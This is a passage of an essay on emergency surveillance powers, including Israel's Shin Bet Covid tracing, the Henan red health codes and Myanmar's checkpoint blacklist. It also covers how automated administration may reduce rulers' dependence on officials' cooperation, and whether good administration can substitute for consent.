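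Aid agencies have also withheld necessities to get people registered, though for better reasons. In June 2019 the World Food Programme suspended food for about 850,000 people in Sanaa, the capital of Yemen, after finding that people connected with the Houthi authorities were diverting it. The agency wanted biometric registration so that rations would reach the families on its lists. The Houthis objected to its control of the data, and deliveries resumed in August after the two sides agreed on a registration scheme. The agency was trying to stop real theft, but hungry families lost food for two months over a dispute in which they had no say, and they were hardly free to refuse when they later gave their fingerprints.

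Registration is not always involuntary when services depend on it. A ration office needs to know whom it has fed, but enrolment is closer to a choice when people who decline can still get the same food another way, such as with a paper card that a local committee vouches for, and are not flagged for declining. The office also has to keep the ration list away from the security services, or people will have to risk their safety to get food. A few people will use the alternative to collect twice. The agency can estimate that loss by visiting a sample of households, then decide whether preventing it matters more than letting people refuse.

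Electronic payment makes such alternatives more urgent. Under a paper system, an unregistered family could live on a cousin's spare ration or buy bread for cash, and a shopkeeper could ignore their lack of registration. If every shop in the zone accepts only the electronic wallet, that family has to enrol, leave or ask somebody else to buy its food, and each extra purchase appears on that person's record.

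## Emergency measures and how they are reused

An aid agency has to persuade people to enrol, or make life hard for those who don't. A government that already holds records on everyone doesn't need to do either when it faces a sudden threat, because it can give itself the power to use those records.

In ordinary times, a security service needs a law to track the phones of sick people, and parliament can amend or reject the bill. In an emergency, the government declares a threat and issues a decree under the constitution or an older law. Parliament votes late or not at all, and judges hesitate to overrule officials who say they must act quickly. An expiry date is meant to restore the ordinary procedure, but the government can often postpone it. Israel declared a state of emergency in 1948 and has renewed it ever since.

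### When a state may suspend rights

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend some of its obligations under the treaty only when a public emergency threatens "the life of the nation" and the state has officially proclaimed it. Each measure may go only as far as the situation strictly requires. It may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion, or breach the state's other international obligations, which for an occupier include the Geneva Convention. The state must immediately notify the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, of what it has suspended and why, and tell them when the suspension ends. It can never suspend certain rights, including the right to life, freedom from torture and slavery, recognition as a person before the law, and freedom of thought and religion.

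Tracking software mostly affects privacy, free movement and peaceful assembly, none of which is on that list. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, requires that a measure last no longer, apply no more widely and cover no more than is strictly necessary. A tracing scheme could therefore pass the test in March and fail it in August, even if the software stayed the same. States can also restrict privacy and movement to protect public health without derogating, if they meet the Covenant's ordinary proportionality test, so many emergency schemes never lead to a notification.

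The Covenant binds Israel, which ratified it in 1991. China has signed but not ratified it, and Myanmar has done neither, so people in both countries have had to rely on whatever protection their own institutions offer.

### Tracing Covid contacts in Israel

For nearly two decades, Israeli phone companies had been giving the Shin Bet records of who contacted whom and where each phone was, but not what people said. The records went into a database called the Tool. Cahane (2021) explains in *The Collapsed Bridge Loan* that the law behind the database was public. Israelis did not learn that the Tool existed until 2020, when a newspaper exposed it after the government had begun using it to trace Covid infections.

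The Health Ministry sent the Shin Bet each patient's name, identity number, phone number and date of diagnosis. The agency traced the phone's movements over the previous 14 days and identified people who had spent at least 15 minutes within two metres of the patient. The ministry then texted those people, telling them to isolate at home. The method required no app or consent and worked even with basic phones.

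The Shin Bet's first uses of the tracing, around 8 March 2020, had no legal basis. A week later the government issued emergency regulations. On 19 March the Supreme Court ruled that the tracing would have to stop within days unless the newly elected parliament set up committees to oversee it. Parliament did so, and on 31 March one of those committees approved a government decision that replaced the regulations. That decision relied on a clause in the Shin Bet law that lets the government give the agency new tasks to protect "essential national security interests".

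Civil rights groups, an Arab-led party alliance, a lawyer and the journalists' union challenged the decision. On 26 April 2020, the Supreme Court of Israel held in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* that the clause covers a health crisis only if the danger is severe and so imminent that there is no time to develop a better alternative. Covid had met that test in March. But the court's president, Esther Hayut, reasoned that urgency carries less weight as time passes, and parliament had already had several weeks to debate a law. To continue after 30 April, the government had to start legislating, and the court would let it continue for only a few more weeks while it did. The government objected that a law could make an exceptional power permanent. Hayut replied that parliament could pass a temporary law.

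To protect journalists' sources, the court also ruled that the Shin Bet could trace a journalist only with the journalist's consent. Justice Noam Sohlberg dissented on this point because the rule would delay warnings to people a sick journalist had exposed. Deputy President Hanan Melcer wanted any future law to bar the use of tracing data in criminal investigations and trials.

In July, parliament passed a law that was to last six months. It let the government use the Shin Bet for tracing for at most 21 days at a time, with a committee's approval, and only while new cases exceeded 200 a day.

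### How well the tracing worked

The State Comptroller of Israel's October 2020 report, *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, counted 499,577 contacts whom the Shin Bet had located through phone data by 3 August. Of these, 17,719 tested positive, or about 3.5%. As with security flags, most of the people the software picked out were not the people it was meant to find. Of the contacts that human investigators found by questioning patients, about 24% tested positive.

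The comparison is somewhat biased against phone tracking, because patients can easily name the people they live with, who are most likely to catch the virus, but not a stranger on a bus. After adjusting for relatives and duplicates, the Health Ministry put the phone method's later success rate at 7.3%. The Comptroller also credited the Shin Bet with finding nearly 30% of all confirmed patients, and recommended using phone data alongside interviews rather than dropping it.

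The Shin Bet called the audit's data outdated and cited Health Ministry figures showing that its tracing alone had located 35.8% of infected people and had probably prevented 304 deaths (The Jerusalem Post, *End Shin Bet surveillance of corona-infected citizens*). But a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News (2021) reported that, as of December, surveillance alone accounted for only 7% of the cases detected. The two figures must use different periods or definitions. A later audit by the State Comptroller of Israel (2021) found that by late January 2021 the two methods together had identified only 48% of 598,207 confirmed cases as contacts before they tested positive.

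Israel also had a voluntary alternative, an app called Shield, which had about 900,000 users in August 2020. In one week that summer, 71,600 people downloaded it and 74,000 removed it. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI), one of the petitioners, argued that reliance on the Shin Bet made people less willing to install the app and delayed the hiring and training of investigators. The first claim is plausible but hard to prove, since contact-tracing apps also struggled in many countries where no security service was tracing contacts.

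The court rejected two of ACRI's petitions in the summer of 2020 before accepting much of the next one (ACRI, 2021). On 1 March 2021, six of seven judges let the law stand but ended general tracing. The Shin Bet could then trace only patients who did not cooperate with investigators, according to the summary of the ruling in *Surveillance Technology against COVID19*, from Israel's mission in Geneva. The law expired that July. When the Omicron variant appeared in November, the government revived the tracing through regulations. The court allowed this, relying partly on classified evidence that the petitioners could not see, but the regulations lapsed after five days because too few members of parliament would support a new law.

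### Red codes for bank depositors

In China during the pandemic, people had to show a coloured health code on their phones to enter shops, stations and offices. A red code was meant for people with Covid and their close contacts, and it stopped them from travelling or entering public places.

In April 2022 four small banks in Henan province froze withdrawals after an alleged fraud. Customers travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their savings and protest outside the banking regulator. In June their health codes began to turn red. Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that some people's codes were still green when they arrived and turned red after officials identified them as aggrieved depositors.

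The city's Communist Party disciplinary commission found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, only 446 of them in Zhengzhou. The codes restricted the depositors' movement with no police posted at stations. Feng Xianbin, a senior party official for legal affairs, and Zhang Linlin, the head of the city's Youth League, made the decision, and three others carried it out on their instructions. Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* reports that those responsible included the director and deputy director of a "social control" department in the city's Covid headquarters.

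The commission acted quickly, announcing its investigation on 17 June and the punishment of all five officials on 22 June. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reported openly that they had abused their power for "non-epidemic reasons". But the party was disciplining its own officials. The depositors had no say in the punishment and no independent court that could order the city not to tamper with the codes.

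Within weeks the codes of some depositors turned red again. On 8 July an official on the city's hotline told Yicai Global that the authorities had received such reports but did not yet know the reason. The cause may have been a new abuse or a leftover entry in the database, and a depositor stuck at a barrier could not tell which. China dropped most health code checks that December, when it stopped trying to eliminate Covid.

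### The list at Myanmar's checkpoints

In February 2021 Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government and declared a state of emergency for one year. It extended the emergency six months at a time until the end of July 2025. Many civil servants walked out in what they called the Civil Disobedience Movement, and armed groups formed across the country.

Myanmar's military deployed the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System in March 2024, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *Privacy violations and discrimination in Myanmar*. The system runs on computers at checkpoints, hotels and other public places. An official scans a traveller's identity card, enters its number or photographs the traveller's face, and the software looks for a match on the authorities' wanted list. Unlike the platform in Xinjiang, it seems mainly to search a list instead of predicting who might be dangerous, so most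 of its errors would be mistaken identities. The choice of whom to list is political, and the list reportedly includes former political prisoners whom the military had released under amnesties.

In BNI's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents*, Ko Kaung Naing Oo, a civil servant on strike, described being checked at the border bridge in Tachileik. An immigration officer entered his card number and showed him the result, "Black List". The officer did not arrest him but would not let him leave the country. BNI also reports an official order confirming that the authorities use the system to arrest deserters, fugitives and "revolutionary activists".

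The military said that the system flagged 1,657 "fugitives" between 7 March and 21 May 2025, about 22 a day, and that police then arrested them. BNI cites a Mandalay police statement of about 1,650 arrests between March and April. The two numbers are so close that they may well describe the same people. Neither covers the period after 21 May 2025, and there seems to be no public running total. ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership* (2026) reports, from the military's own data, that the authorities detained over 20,000 people for online content between 2024 and May 2026, but it does not attribute those arrests to this system.

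The list and the suppliers are less certain. Mizzima's *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system* (2026) relays a claim by the Spring Revolution Database, a group that documents the military's abuses, that the system targets about 50,000 people. The group also says the software is Russian and the Chinese company Huawei provides the facial recognition and biometric data. Other reports conflict on who built which parts.

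The military has meanwhile connected more of daily life to the same identity records. Anyone re-registering a SIM card must link the number to a national identity card and a photograph of their face. EngageMedia's *Myanmar Digital Coup Quarterly* (2026) cites a report that the authorities are using the system to check people whose bank accounts have been closed, and arresting some of them. If that is right, having a bank account closed can now lead to arrest, which is roughly the reverse of the Henan abuse.

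### Why some systems are easier to reuse

A rule that limits a system to one purpose helps only if somebody outside the office that runs it can enforce the rule. Henan had such a rule for its health codes, and *Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud* (Cao, 2022) reports that investigators said they would punish violations of the province's existing regulations. The rule gave them grounds to punish the five officials afterwards, but the software had evidently let officials turn a code red without a positive test or a contact record. A better design would have required one of these and logged who changed each code.

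The misuse was also easier to discover in Henan than it usually is. Each depositor could see his own code change colour and compare it with the codes of people who had taken the same train. Hundreds of people with the same bank and the same red code soon worked out the reason, complained online and told reporters. China does not have a free press, but its commercial and state media covered the story once it was public. In Myanmar, a man on the list may learn of it only when an officer stops him. Independent outlets, which now work largely from exile, can warn travellers, but no official has to answer them.

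Deleting emergency data limits its reuse, but not the reuse of other data the agency keeps. The Shin Bet stored its Covid data on separate servers, gave a few dozen employees access, and deleted the data after 7 days, later 14. The Comptroller still found four breaches of the rules. The Shin Bet also kept the Tool, with its records on everyone.

In May 2021, while the Covid law was still in force, Israeli police and Palestinian protesters clashed at the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem. The Shin Bet used its phone tracking to text hundreds of Palestinians it believed had taken part, warning that it would hold them accountable for violence. Some of the messages went to the wrong people. ACRI's *Threatening Messages from the Shin Bet to Arab Citizens and Residents* (2024) argues that the agency selected recipients by nationality as well as location, and that such texts frighten people away from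 lawful protest and prayer. The agency admitted flaws in how it sent the messages but, according to The Independent, called the tool "proportionate, balanced and most reasonable". There is no evidence that the agency used health data. Security is the Shin Bet's normal job, so the limits on Covid tracing did not apply.

The court's response was much weaker this time. The state argued that the agency's power to question suspects and prevent offences covered the texts, and said it had learned lessons. The judges suggested that ACRI withdraw its petition, and dismissed it in April 2024 without barring such messages. One reason for the difference may be who received the texts. Covid tracing affected every Israeli voter, and members of parliament from opposing parties worked together to stop it. Most Palestinians in East Jerusalem cannot vote in parliamentary elections, so few politicians had much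 to gain from taking up their complaint.

The Tool still exists, and a petition challenging the law behind it was still pending when I-CONnect's *Future Proofing Surveillance Law in Israel* examined the government's proposal to amend that law. In July 2026 Israel's Channel 12 reported that the Shin Bet was using communications data to monitor journalists and their sources, particularly critics of the government. ACRI then appealed to the agency and the attorney general (*The Shin Bet is Surveilling Journalists and Their Sources*, 2026). If Channel 12's allegation is accurate, the protection that journalists won in 2020 covered only Covid tracing.

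Expiry dates worked in Israel because the power ended unless a majority voted to renew it, and in November 2021 there was no majority for renewal. In Myanmar the military renewed its own emergency powers, so the expiry dates did not limit it. Even an effective expiry date usually ends only the legal power and leaves the software and the list in place. Myanmar's emergency formally ended in July 2025, and the coup leader became a civilian president in April 2026 after partial elections. In July 2026, according to ACLED, the military was still using the system to identify, track and arrest dissidents.

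## Cooperation, refusal and resistance

Many of Myanmar's civil servants walked out after the coup of February 2021, betting that the army could not govern without them. The army has carried on with the staff who stayed, new recruits and, since 2024, software at its checkpoints. Similar strikes have helped to bring down other rulers. Political theorists argue that such strikes work because rulers depend on people's cooperation, but automation may reduce that dependence.

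### Why rulers need people to obey

The best-known version of this explanation comes from the American political scientist Gene Sharp. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp argues that rulers get their power from other people, who accept their authority, obey them and work for them. *Review Essay*, by the social scientist Brian Martin, lists Sharp's other sources of power as skills, material resources, the means to punish and "intangible factors" such as habit. Punishment also depends on other people, who make the arrests and guard the cells. In *Social Power and Political Freedom*, Sharp adds the condition that people have to keep disobeying after the ruler starts punishing them for it.

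Martin calls this a consent theory of power, but "consent" here includes obedience out of fear. Mira "consents" whenever she queues at the turnstile, though she has authorised nobody to rule her, so "cooperation" is a clearer word. Martin also objects that dividing society into rulers and subjects fits a dictator and his people better than it fits a bureaucracy, where many people are both. A registry clerk in an occupied town lives under the occupier and also does its work, which is why Article 54 of the Fourth Geneva Convention protects her if she refuses for reasons of conscience.

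The philosopher Hannah Arendt reached a similar view through a different argument. For her, power is people's ability to act together, while violence relies on tools that somebody must be willing to use. In a passage from her book *On Violence*, reprinted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she wrote that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. Only robot soldiers could change this, because they would "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". In an earlier version of the argument, *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) cited a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". The forecast was badly wrong about the date, but her argument does not depend on it.

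Arendt was thinking of killing, but an administering power mostly does paperwork and surveillance, and software can take over much of that without robots. She thought even the worst ruler needed informers, and they are the people whom bulk interception of phone calls most directly replaces.

Hannah Arendt doubted that refusal by subjects alone would stop every ruler. Bernstein's *Violence* quotes her view that Gandhi's methods, used against Hitler or Stalin instead of the British, would have ended in "massacre and submission". On that view, much depends on whether the ruler's own soldiers and officials will carry out a massacre.

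### How many people it takes

European governments ruled Africa with few of their own officials. The historian Anthony Kirk-Greene, a former official in Nigeria, called them the "thin white line". Richens (2009), in *The Economic Legacies of the ‘Thin White Line’*, compiled figures for the late 1930s, taking many of the British ones from the same 1938 survey that Kirk-Greene used. Britain had about 1,300 provincial and district administrators for nearly 49 million Africans, about one for every 37,000. Nigeria had 353 of these administrators for 19.9 million people. The Nigerian government employed about 2,000 Europeans, and 193 Europeans served in Nigeria's military.

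Kirk-Greene attributed the small number of colonial officials to coercion, collaborators, confidence and competence, and stressed the last two. Richens sides with the historians who put collaborators first. Chiefs collected taxes, judged disputes and kept order. The National Archives' *UK Government* likewise says that few officials were needed because local elites did much of the daily governing, with the threat of troops behind them. Colonial governments also attempted little. *Masters of all they surveyed?*, a Times Higher Education review of Kirk-Greene's book, notes that most could do little beyond maintaining law and order.

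This dependence constrained the British. Officers had to trace a people's history and set up an authority that its members would accept, and chiefs and farmers frustrated attempts to introduce individual rights to buy and sell land. But the chiefs held the bargaining power, and their subjects did not necessarily benefit from it. Richens finds that colonies with fewer administrators per head grew more slowly after independence, and suggests that rule through chiefs left the poorest and least connected people insecure, particularly over land. Replacing such intermediaries with software would therefore benefit some people, including those who have had to pay them bribes.

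Rulers need far more soldiers and police when the population is hostile. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, compared the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants in past campaigns. The American force that policed occupied Germany had 2.2, about the same as police in the United States. India had 5.7 in Punjab during a Sikh insurgency. Britain had about 20 in Northern Ireland and in Malaya, where in 1952 it used more than 111,000 full-time personnel for 5.5 million people. The number needed depends mostly on the size of the population and very little on the number of guerrillas, because the work consists of guarding and controlling the rest of the population. Military writers have since turned 20 per 1,000 into a rule of thumb. Quinlivan called the cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and said enough troops are necessary for success but do not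 guarantee it.

Suppose, then, that an administering power governs 5 million people who mostly do not want it there. At 20 per 1,000 it needs 100,000 staff. If it has 125,000 available, it can lose 25,000 of them, or 20%, and still govern. In general,

share of refusals it can survive = 1 − (staff needed ÷ staff available)

If automation cuts the number of staff a ruler needs from 100,000 to 25,000, a ruler that employs 125,000 survives even if 80% of them refuse to cooperate. This assumes that the ruler keeps paying five times as many people as it needs, when it may well prefer to save the money or use the software to do more.

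| What the ruler does | Staff needed | Staff available | Refusals it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governs without automation | 100,000 | 125,000 | 25,000 (20%) |
| Automates and keeps all its staff | 25,000 | 125,000 | 100,000 (80%) |
| Automates and dismisses three quarters of its staff | 25,000 | 31,250 | 6,250 (20%) |
| Automates, keeps its staff and does four times as much | 100,000 | 125,000 | 25,000 (20%) |

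A ruler that dismisses three quarters of its staff can reduce its exposure to refusal by choosing whom to keep. Without that selection, it would in theory be as exposed as before. Suppose 30% of the original 125,000 staff would refuse an order to clear a village. Without automation, the remaining 87,500 are too few to govern. With automation, the ruler needs only 25,000, and can find them among the 87,500 if it knows who would obey. The platform in Xinjiang already scored officials on how well they completed their tasks.

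The model is crude because it treats all staff as interchangeable, though a strike by every train driver does more harm than one by the same number of guards. It also leaves out contagion. A policeman who would never refuse alone might do so after seeing a hundred colleagues refuse, so a ruler with a margin of 20% could fall after a much smaller group begins to refuse. And many officials never refuse openly but work slowly or fill in forms without checking anything, as the tired officials in Xinjiang did.

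The number of staff a ruler needs also depends on how the ruler behaves. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that armies fighting insurgents abroad needed more troops per inhabitant when they relied on coercion than when they tried to win people over. If so, harsh rule requires more staff, and automation reduces the number needed.

### Ruling through local officials

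If rulers depend on local cooperation, those who share power with local people should face less resistance. Ferwerda and Miller (2014) tested this on wartime France in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*. After the armistice of June 1940, the Germans governed the north and west directly and left the rest to a French government based in Vichy. The line between the zones cut through several departments, so similar neighbouring municipalities came under different rulers almost by chance. Ferwerda and Miller compared these municipalities and found significantly less resistance under Vichy. They attribute this to co-optation, meaning that political groups with a share in government resisted less, while violence was greater in regions where groups excluded by Vichy were dominant.

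That result would imply that a ruler who replaces local officials with software could face more resistance, because a share in power would have kept some of those officials from opposing the ruler. But Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, found that the Germans had deliberately placed the demarcation line to keep strategic railways in their own zone, and railways were what the Resistance most wanted to blow up. Using Ferwerda and Miller's own sabotage data, they found that municipalities with a double-track line averaged 1.8 acts of sabotage in the German zone and 2.1 in the Vichy zone, while those without one averaged about 0.13 in both.

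Kocher and Monteiro compared only municipalities that had a double-track railway and lay within five kilometres of the line between the zones. Those in the German zone saw more sabotage, 3.4 acts against 2.3, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. With only 31 municipalities in the comparison, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The evidence for co-optation largely disappears, although a modest effect remains possible. Ferwerda and Miller circulated a response in 2015.

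French politics also affected resistance and collaboration under German occupation. Monteiro and Kocher's *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44* reports preliminary results from a French archive of 160,000 file cards, showing that repression and resistance were both more intense where the far left and far right were strong. Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro's *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* argues that nationalism does not reliably produce resistance, because domestic rivalries and the international situation led many French people to acquiesce or collaborate. An occupier may therefore find willing staff for reasons that have little to do with how it governs.

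In a study of German-occupied Belarus, Zhukov (2017) argues that forces supplied from outside depend less on the local population and so have less reason to treat it well. Partisan attacks on German personnel provoked reprisals against civilians, but attacks on the railways did not, and disrupting the Germans' supplies reduced the violence. The same incentive probably applies to rulers who use software hosted in another country, since that is also a resource from outside. *The Political Legacy of Nazi Annexation* (Cannella, Makarin and Pique, 2021) compares areas on either side of another wartime boundary, in northern Italy, and finds harsher persecution where Germany took over the administration than where Italian Fascists kept it. The areas under German control also gave more support to radical parties after the war. The difference in persecution is consistent with the idea that dependence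 on local officials restrains a ruler but does not prove it, because the Fascists were harsh too and the Germans may have been worse for other reasons.

### Cameras and protest in China

The best study of whether AI reduces resistance is *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They combined news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly 3 million government purchases. After unrest in an area, local authorities bought more facial recognition software and cameras.

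Authorities that expect unrest may buy cameras in advance, so simply comparing places with more and fewer cameras would be misleading. "AI-tocracy", a study of facial recognition in China, therefore used the weather, which affects how much people protest but which local officials cannot control. Where authorities had bought more facial recognition, good weather for protests led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. In the two years after winning a government contract, a firm produced about 49% more software products, including commercial ones, so repression helped to fund further development of the technology.

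The design is clever and the result is believable, but the data cover only protests that news outlets reported. A government that buys cameras may also get better at suppressing news, which would also reduce the number of protests in the data. The study examines protests by citizens, not refusals by officials, so it does not show that authorities with more cameras can manage with fewer police.

Unrest might also take longer to appear. Arendt feared bureaucracy because it leaves nobody who "could even be asked to answer for what is being done" (quoted in The Marginalian's *Hannah Arendt on How Bureaucracy Fuels Violence*, 2013). She thought this was among the strongest causes of the 1960s rebellions. If she was right, automated refusals like Mira's will anger people even while cameras keep them off the streets. The Chinese data end in 2020, so they cannot show whether unrest came later.

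### Refusing from inside

In September 2014, 43 reservists from Israel's Unit 8200 published a letter to the prime minister and the army's leadership refusing to take part in further actions against Palestinians. They wrote that the unit's surveillance made no distinction between people involved in violence and everyone else. Some of them told reporters that they had collected details of Palestinians' sex lives, illnesses and debts, which Israeli agencies could use to pressure them into becoming informers. The defence minister condemned the letter, about 200 other members of the unit signed one against it, and the army later dismissed the refusers from reserve duty.

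The unit has thousands of members, so the 43 refusers were probably fewer than 1%, and there is no sign that its work slowed. But their skills were scarce. Few Israelis can follow a phone call in spoken Palestinian Arabic, and a larger refusal by those who can would have left many calls unheard. Now that the unit has reportedly trained a language model on such calls and commanders can read translated intercepts, a similar refusal would hinder the army less.

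The letter did inform the public about the unit's work. The reports on the language model also came partly from people inside Israeli intelligence. By reducing staff, automation may leave fewer people who could expose an abuse, as well as fewer who could refuse to commit it.

Officials can also change their minds on the job. In October 1943 the Germans set out to deport Denmark's Jews. Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in Copenhagen, leaked the date, and Danes hid Jews and ferried about 7,000 of them to neutral Sweden. The Germans caught fewer than 500. Bernstein notes that Arendt cited Denmark as an example of what nonviolent resistance could do. She explained this partly by the fact that Germans posted there had met open opposition from Danes for years and no longer carried out their orders reliably. Sweden was close and Denmark's Jewish community was small, so Poles or Dutch people could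 not simply have copied the Danes. But Duckwitz could warn the Danes because the deportation depended on officials like him.

### Burnt certificates, second phones and sawn-off lamp posts

Residents who don't work for the ruler can still withhold their data. A 1907 law in the Transvaal, then a British colony in southern Africa, required Indian and Chinese residents to register with their fingerprints and carry a certificate. Mohandas Gandhi, a lawyer in Johannesburg, organised a boycott. By the end of November only about 500 of some 13,000 Indians had registered. The government jailed Gandhi and other leaders, then reached a compromise with him in January 1908. Indians would register voluntarily, and Gandhi understood that the government would repeal the law in return.

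Most Indians registered, but the government kept the law in force. On 16 August 1908, a crowd outside the Hamidia Mosque in Johannesburg soaked more than 2,000 certificates in paraffin and burned them in a large cauldron. Many of the protesters later went to prison. The fire destroyed only the holders' copies, and the government still had their fingerprints. The boycott of 1907 had threatened the system more, because it left the register almost empty. The campaign lasted until 1914 and won recognition of Indian marriages and the end of a hated tax, but fingerprinting continued. Under the settlement, a certificate with the holder's thumbprint became conclusive proof of the right to enter the country.

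Withholding data today often means avoiding an app. Israelis removed the voluntary Covid app Shield about as fast as they installed it. In Hong Kong, the contact-tracing app gradually became compulsory for entering restaurants and public buildings. Some residents bought cheap second phones to run it in 2021, and police arrested several people for showing lookalike apps at the door. Avoidance works best when enough people do it for innocent reasons. In Xinjiang, the platform's list of suspicious types included people who had stopped using a smartphone, so avoiding surveillance attracted more of it.

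On 24 August 2019, protesters in Hong Kong sawed through "smart" lamp posts and pulled them down with ropes because they suspected that the posts contained facial recognition. The government denied this and said that the posts collected data on traffic, weather and air quality. The protesters could not check this and had little reason to trust the government at that point. Breaking a camera interrupts surveillance only until someone replaces it, and it can lead to a prison sentence. If the suspicion was mistaken, the protesters destroyed some traffic sensors and did little to hinder the police.

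### Engineers, suppliers, power and data

The main objection is that automation only shifts a ruler's dependence elsewhere. A ruler that needs fewer guards needs more engineers, cloud companies, electricity and data, and can lose any of them through breakdown or refusal. The staffing model can account for this by setting a separate minimum for each essential group, with the system starting to fail when any group falls below its minimum. Suppose the automated system needs 500 engineers and has 600. It survives the refusal of 80% of the general staff, but it starts to fail when more than 100 engineers, or about 17%, walk out.

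Engineers are harder to replace than guards, and those who live abroad can often resign without risking prison, unlike a striking clerk in Myanmar. But a ruler can afford to pay a staff of 600 very well and vet them closely, and most of them will never meet the people their software governs. A database also keeps working for weeks or months after its engineers leave, while a checkpoint closes the day its guards leave. As AI agents take over more of the maintenance, the ruler will need fewer engineers.

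Workers at suppliers have been trying to use governments' dependence on their companies for more than fifty years. In 1970 Caroline Hunter, a chemist at the American company Polaroid, and her colleague Ken Williams discovered that South Africa used Polaroid's instant cameras for pass photographs. They started a boycott, and Polaroid dismissed Hunter. In 1971 the company promised to stop selling to the South African government, but its local distributor secretly kept doing so, and Polaroid left the country only in 1977, after the sales were exposed. The protest embarrassed the government and helped start the wider campaign for companies to leave South Africa, but other suppliers could provide cameras, and Black South Africans had to carry passes until 1986.

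Google's case was quicker. In 2018 more than 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, under which the company helped the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Palantir took over much of the work and now builds the Maven system, which was represented at the planning centre for Gaza. Microsoft dismissed several employees who protested against its work for the Israeli military. After press reports it cut off some of Unit 8200's services, but the unit had reportedly already moved its recordings elsewhere. In all three cases the pressure changed what the company did but did not stop the customer. A refusal by suppliers works only if nearly all of them take part or if they withdraw faster than the customer can switch. If a ruler already has a copy of the software on its own servers, even a complete boycott would only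 stop updates.

Automated administration depends on electricity and networks, which are relatively easy to disrupt, as the railways were in France and Belarus. The effect on the population depends on whether the system lets people through or stops them when it fails. A power cut helps the people on Myanmar's wanted list, but under a permit regime it means nobody can pass. Sabotaging a permit system may therefore harm the saboteurs' neighbours more than the ruler, at least until soldiers give up and open the gates.

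Of the things automated rulers depend on, residents have the most direct control over data, since they produce it by carrying phones and showing cards. But few people can live without doing either for long, and a power that also controls food and movement can make refusal even harder. Automated rulers do have new weak points, but a handful of companies and specialists control most of them, and the governed population controls very few.

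A developer could also build refusal into the software. Anthropic attempts this by telling its Claude models to see themselves as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed. A ruler that relied on such a model would again depend on something that could refuse, unless it could get a more obedient model elsewhere.

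## Whether good administration can stand in for consent

Suppose the army that governs Mira's territory replaces its permit office with a good one. The new office removes her brother-in-law from the record for her address. Its software decides applications in four minutes, almost never makes a mistake, applies the same rules to Mira as to citizens of the army's own country, and gives its reasons in her language. She gets her permit and goes to work at the shipyard. The army still writes the rules, and nobody in the territory can change them or dismiss the people who write them.

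If a foreign army ran an office that decided who may go to work, and did so without delay, error, discrimination or secrecy, the usual complaints would not apply. It would still be an open question whether the army has the right to make those decisions.

### The man carried aboard asleep

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, John Locke argued that people can consent to political power tacitly, even by lodging somewhere for a week or travelling freely on the highway. Mira's bus ride to the shipyard does not count as consent even by this standard, because she needs the army's permit to make it. Locke also thought that an unjust conqueror gains no title to rule, that promises made under force do not bind, and that the descendants of a conquered people keep the right to throw off the conqueror's government. By his standards, the improvement in service creates neither consent nor a right to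 rule.

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume attacked the idea of tacit consent. He argued that people can consent by implication only where they think the matter depends on their choice. A peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on daily wages cannot simply leave the country. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who does not accept the captain's authority just by not jumping into the ocean. Hume also imagined a usurper whose troops keep such good order that nobody murmurs against him for ten years, though the people secretly hate him. He argued that their silence is not a promise to obey. Likewise, people in a territory do not consent to its government just because they stop complaining about permits.

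Hume called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation of government but thought it had hardly ever existed. He still held that governments have authority, and he based it on the need for order. Society cannot survive without magistrates, and magistrates are useless unless people obey them, so everyone has a reason to obey. He also thought that a nation comes, in time, to regard a conqueror's family as its native princes.

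This argument helps the army less than it seems to, because it shows only that people need some government. Hume admitted that the case for any particular ruler is often doubtful, and he gave weight to present possession of power mainly because revolutions cause disorder. By that reasoning, an army has a stronger claim to stay if only its own engineers can run its software, which rewards it for making itself hard to replace.

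The American philosopher A. John Simmons has defended Locke's principle since the 1970s. On his account, silence counts as consent only if people know they face a choice, can easily refuse, and will not suffer terribly if they do. Hardly anyone has consented to a state by that standard, so Simmons accepts the awkward conclusion that hardly any state is legitimate. He separates whether a state does good from whether it has a right to rule particular people, which depends on its dealings with them. Similarly, a stranger who repairs Mira's roof without asking may do excellent work, but he has no right to charge her for it.

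The Dutch tax office also fails the test of individual consent. Simmons would accept that and add that people often have other good reasons to obey decent laws. But then individual consent cannot explain what is especially wrong with rule by a foreign army. Collective authorisation can explain more of it, because Dutch voters can replace the government that sets their taxes.

### Bridge slots and security refusals

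In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz treated authority as a service, in a theory that does not start from consent. One person normally has authority over another if the second will act better on the reasons she already has by following the first person's instructions than by using her own judgement. The instructions should rest on reasons that apply to her, not on the private aims of the person giving them. Raz excluded from this authority any matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.

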